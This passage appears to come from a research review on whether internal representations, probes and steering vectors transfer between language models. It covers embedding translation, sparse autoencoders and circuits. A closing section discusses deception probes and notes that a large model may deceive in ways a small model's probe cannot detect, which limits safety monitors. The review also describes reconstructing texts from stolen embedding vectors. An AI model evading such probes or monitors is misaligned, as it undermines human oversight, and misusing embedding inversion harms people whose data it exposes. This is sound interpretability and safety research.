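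Transfer from language to vision was much weaker. The study found that word vectors from language models, when moved into image classifiers trained without text, had 23 per cent of the effect of the classifiers' own vectors. About two-thirds of the gain also went to closely related classes, so much of what transferred was a broad category. Koepke and colleagues also found mostly coarse agreement between vision and language models. They note that earlier successes in matching images with text came from restricted settings, such as collections with only 100 categories.

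### Translating embeddings without paired texts

The maps described so far require the same texts or words in both models. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, learned to translate between text-embedding models without this shared input. Their method, vec2vec, takes a set of vectors from each model, computed from different passages. It trains nonlinear networks to translate each set so that another network can't distinguish the translations from the other model's real vectors. Translating a vector there and back must also return the original, and translation must preserve the inner products among vectors. For one pair of models, dropping either of these last two requirements reduced accuracy from 91 per cent to zero.

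To measure accuracy, they translated a vector and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 real vectors came from the same text.

| Test | Correct match is nearest |
|---|---|
| Ordinary passages, between text models | 82–100% |
| Medical records, between text models | 1–60%, but 100% for one pair of models |
| Ordinary passages, to or from CLIP | 0–72% |

Some of these tests were easier than they look, because three of the five text models are built on BERT, an older Google language model, and their vectors matched 99 to 100 per cent of the time without translation. But vec2vec's translations also matched 82 to 100 per cent of the time for the other pairs, whose untranslated vectors matched no better than chance.

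Jha and colleagues consider this compelling evidence for a strong version of the platonic hypothesis, in which models with the same objective and type of data converge closely enough that a translation between them can be learned without paired examples. The result shows that the shape of a set of vectors can reveal which vector belongs to which text, but not that the distances match, because a nonlinear translator can bend one space to fit another. Training was unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several runs. The drop on medical records could come from the translator, which was trained only on general questions and answers, or from real differences between the models.

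The method needs only vectors from the unknown model, not access to the model itself. This creates a security risk, because someone who stole a database of vectors could translate them and reconstruct parts of the original texts. For some pairs of models, the researchers recovered information from up to 80 per cent of a sample of company emails. But the vectors were the models' final outputs, so an outsider who wanted to study the internal layers of a closed language model would still need its activations.

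### Matching feature dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder has two directions for each feature, one for detecting it in an activation and one for adding it back. Chen and colleagues moved a whole dictionary of these features from a smaller model to a larger one. They mapped the larger model's activation into the smaller model's coordinates, applied the smaller model's autoencoder, and mapped the result back. Because the maps are linear apart from a constant, these steps together form a sparse autoencoder for the larger model.

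The moved dictionaries were better than random ones but clearly worse than dictionaries trained on the larger model. One reason is that the map from the smaller model can't reach every dimension of the larger model's activations. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions and Gemma 2 9B's have 3,584, so a dictionary moved from the smaller model misses at least 1,280. In the Pythia pair, though, starting training from a moved dictionary reduced the computation needed to reach a given quality by 30 to 50 per cent, even after counting the computation used to fit the maps.

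Chen and colleagues also examined which features transferred well between the GPT-2 models. They had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content, such as turning a list of fruit into a list of pets. They classed features that responded to every version as structural and the rest as semantic. Structural features, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly. The researchers suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly for more specific concepts.

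Bello and colleagues looked for a direct relationship between the dictionaries of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They paired the 16,384 features of each dictionary by position in the list and fitted a linear map from one dictionary to the other. The remaining error (the square root of the sum of squares) was about 114, far below the error for random matrices.

But the order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, and chance could produce the same number. If every feature vector has length 1, as is usual, the total before fitting is √16,384 = 128. A linear fit from 3,584 unrelated coordinates would remove about 3,584/16,384, or 22 per cent, of the squared total, and leave

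128 × √0.78 = 113

The random matrices may have given a larger error only because their entries were larger, so the steering experiments are much better evidence for the hypothesis than this comparison.

Sparse autoencoders can learn different features even when they are trained on the same model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations with different random seeds. In a large autoencoder for Llama 3 8B, only about 30 per cent of the features had a match under another seed. If autoencoders for two models learn different features, researchers should first check how much the features differ between two autoencoders for the same model.

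A shared curve can produce such mismatches. Suppose a model places the months evenly around a flat circle, and an autoencoder has four features to represent them. One seed might learn directions that point at January, April, July and October. February lies 30 degrees past January, so its activation is 0.87 times the January direction plus 0.5 times the April direction. The four directions can rebuild every month exactly, using at most two features for each.

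A dictionary trained with another seed might learn directions for February, May, August and November. This dictionary is the first one turned by 30 degrees, so it is just as accurate and sparse. No feature in one dictionary has an exact counterpart in the other, yet both describe the same circle in the same plane. Researchers would have to compare groups of features and the planes they span to find this shared structure. Curvature may explain only part of the mismatch between seeds, since a dictionary can also divide up ordinary concepts in several ways.

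In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models* (2024), Michael Lan and colleagues matched features from separately trained dictionaries by how closely their activity correlated, and found significant similarity between the feature spaces of different language models. This supports the view that many features, though not necessarily all, have counterparts in other models.

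Other methods train dictionaries for several models together. A crosscoder has one encoder per model, adds their outputs to form a common code, and rebuilds every model's activation from it. Universal sparse autoencoders encode one model's activation and learn to rebuild the others' from that code. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, distinguish translating one model's activations into another's from matching individual features one to one. In their experiments, training for one goal did not reliably achieve the other. A crosscoder's individual encoders generally couldn't translate between models, because the common code relied on input from every model.

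Dhimoila and colleagues combined several training goals and found that pairing 1 per cent of the data was enough to match individual items. Without pairs, their methods could not match items on real embeddings. Vec2vec did so without pairs, but it uses flexible nonlinear networks instead of sparse dictionaries, and the two studies tested different settings.

### Circuits

There is little evidence that circuits can be transferred between models. Chen and colleagues came closest to showing this, with a feature in GPT-2 small that switches off a later attention head by directing its attention to a marker at the start of the text. After they mapped the feature to GPT-2 medium, it still helped switch off a head there, but it also made attention more active, and they did not know why.

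A map between activations can carry over the signal that a circuit reads or writes. It doesn't identify which heads and neurons in the larger model implement the circuit. Researchers would have to trace the circuit again, although knowing what to look for could shorten the search.

### Predicting two months from ten

A small experiment could test whether the month circle transfers in detail. Researchers would fit a rotation from model A to model B on ten months, then use it to predict B's vectors for the other two, say March and September. In a simplified example that uses only the plane of the circle, model A has January at 0 degrees, February at 30, and March at 65 rather than the evenly spaced 60. The ten fitted months have the same arrangement in model B, turned by 40 degrees, so the rotation predicts that B's March is at 105 degrees.

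If B's March is at 95 degrees, it is still the month nearest to the prediction, so a lenient test would count this as a success. But the researchers could have made a better guess without model A, by placing March at 100 degrees, halfway between B's February at 70 and April at 130. Passing the lenient test therefore shows only that both models arrange the months in a circle. If B's March is at 105 degrees, the rotation beats the halfway guess, which is evidence that the models also share a departure from the ideal circle. One month could match by luck, so the researchers should repeat the test for all 66 ways of leaving out two months and compare the results with those for shuffled months.

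Failure would be harder to interpret. Model B might have no month circle, or it might have one with different proportions, which a map could match only by stretching. "March" might be ambiguous in the prompt because it is also a verb. Ten months may also be too few to determine the rotation. After researchers subtract the average, the ten vectors span at most nine directions, so the fit can't predict any part of March that lies outside them.

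A control with twelve unrelated concepts, such as household objects, would test whether success depends on the calendar. It would be better to fit one map on several thousand other words and use it to predict both the months and the objects than to fit a separate map on ten items from each set. Even if the two models had identical geometries, the positions of ten objects might be almost no help in predicting the positions of "spoon" and "lamp".

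| Months | Household objects | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted well | Predicted well | The models agree about much of the vocabulary |
| Predicted well | Predicted badly | Transfer depends on a strong pattern such as the calendar |
| Predicted badly | Predicted well | Something specific to the months differs, such as the prompt or their tokens |
| Predicted badly | Predicted badly | The geometries differ, or the map is poor |

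The Jacobian-space study used a similar design with ordinary words. Its results favour the first row, at least for words common enough to have their own token in every model.

### Deception and other safety-relevant concepts

For safety, researchers would most like to transfer tools for concepts such as deception. The theory behind the month circle offers little help, because deception has no known symmetry. Lies don't fall at regular intervals along a scale. No obvious group of words identifies them either, because a text can discuss lying without containing a lie, and a successful lie reads like the truth.

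Different models may represent deception in similar ways when they read about it, because they train on similar novels, news and court reports. But whether a model uses the same representation when its own answer is deceptive may depend on the later training that turns it into an assistant, which differs between developers.

None of the transfer experiments described here tested deception. The truthfulness probes come closest, but they detect whether an answer is true, not whether the model believes it. The steering vector for refusal, a behaviour that comes from later training, did transfer, but only between two models from the same developer.

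Sadeghi and Becker also tested a concept that depends on the model itself: whether it can answer a factual question correctly. They labelled each question using six of the model's own answers. Moved probes kept 89 to 96 per cent of their above-chance performance. Moved steering vectors were only 30 to 79 per cent as effective as native ones at getting a model to say "I don't know" instead of giving an uncertain wrong answer. The probe result is encouraging, but the model would have declined to answer most of the questions labelled unanswerable. The probes may therefore mainly detect that the model is about to decline, which is easier than detecting that it will answer wrongly.

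For many concepts, researchers can run the same labelled texts through the new model and fit a new probe with little work, so they don't need to move the old one. Moving a probe would help more when labels are hard to obtain for the new model. For example, researchers might have trained a small model to deceive but have no confirmed cases of deception by a large one. Without such cases, though, they couldn't check whether the moved probe works on the large model.

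A large model could also have ways of deceiving that a small model can't represent, so a probe from the small model might miss the behaviour that makes the large one dangerous. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* found a related limit in the directions between items in 44 vision and language encoders. A linear map could align the semantic part of these directions across models, but not the part specific to each model's capabilities.

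### Studying the data instead of the model

Despite these limits, the data account supports optimism about interpretability, because it implies that studying a network is partly studying its data. If a regularity in text produces the month circle, finding that circle in one model doesn't become obsolete when a new model replaces it. Researchers could also use public text to predict which shapes a closed model's representations are likely to have.

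Simon and colleagues hope for a mathematical theory of learning that would support this kind of prediction. They compare the theory to physics and interpretability to biology, and expect the theory and interpretability to help each other. They also argue that a clear description of how models work would make them easier to regulate.

Such a theory may not be enough for a safety monitor, which needs a particular direction in a particular model. Simon and colleagues expect the theory to deal mainly with coarse, average quantities and to give up detail for insight. Predicting a closed model's representations from its data is also difficult when the developer keeps the data secret. Even with the data, researchers would need to know how the model learns, since a transformer and an LSTM trained on the same text represented numbers differently.
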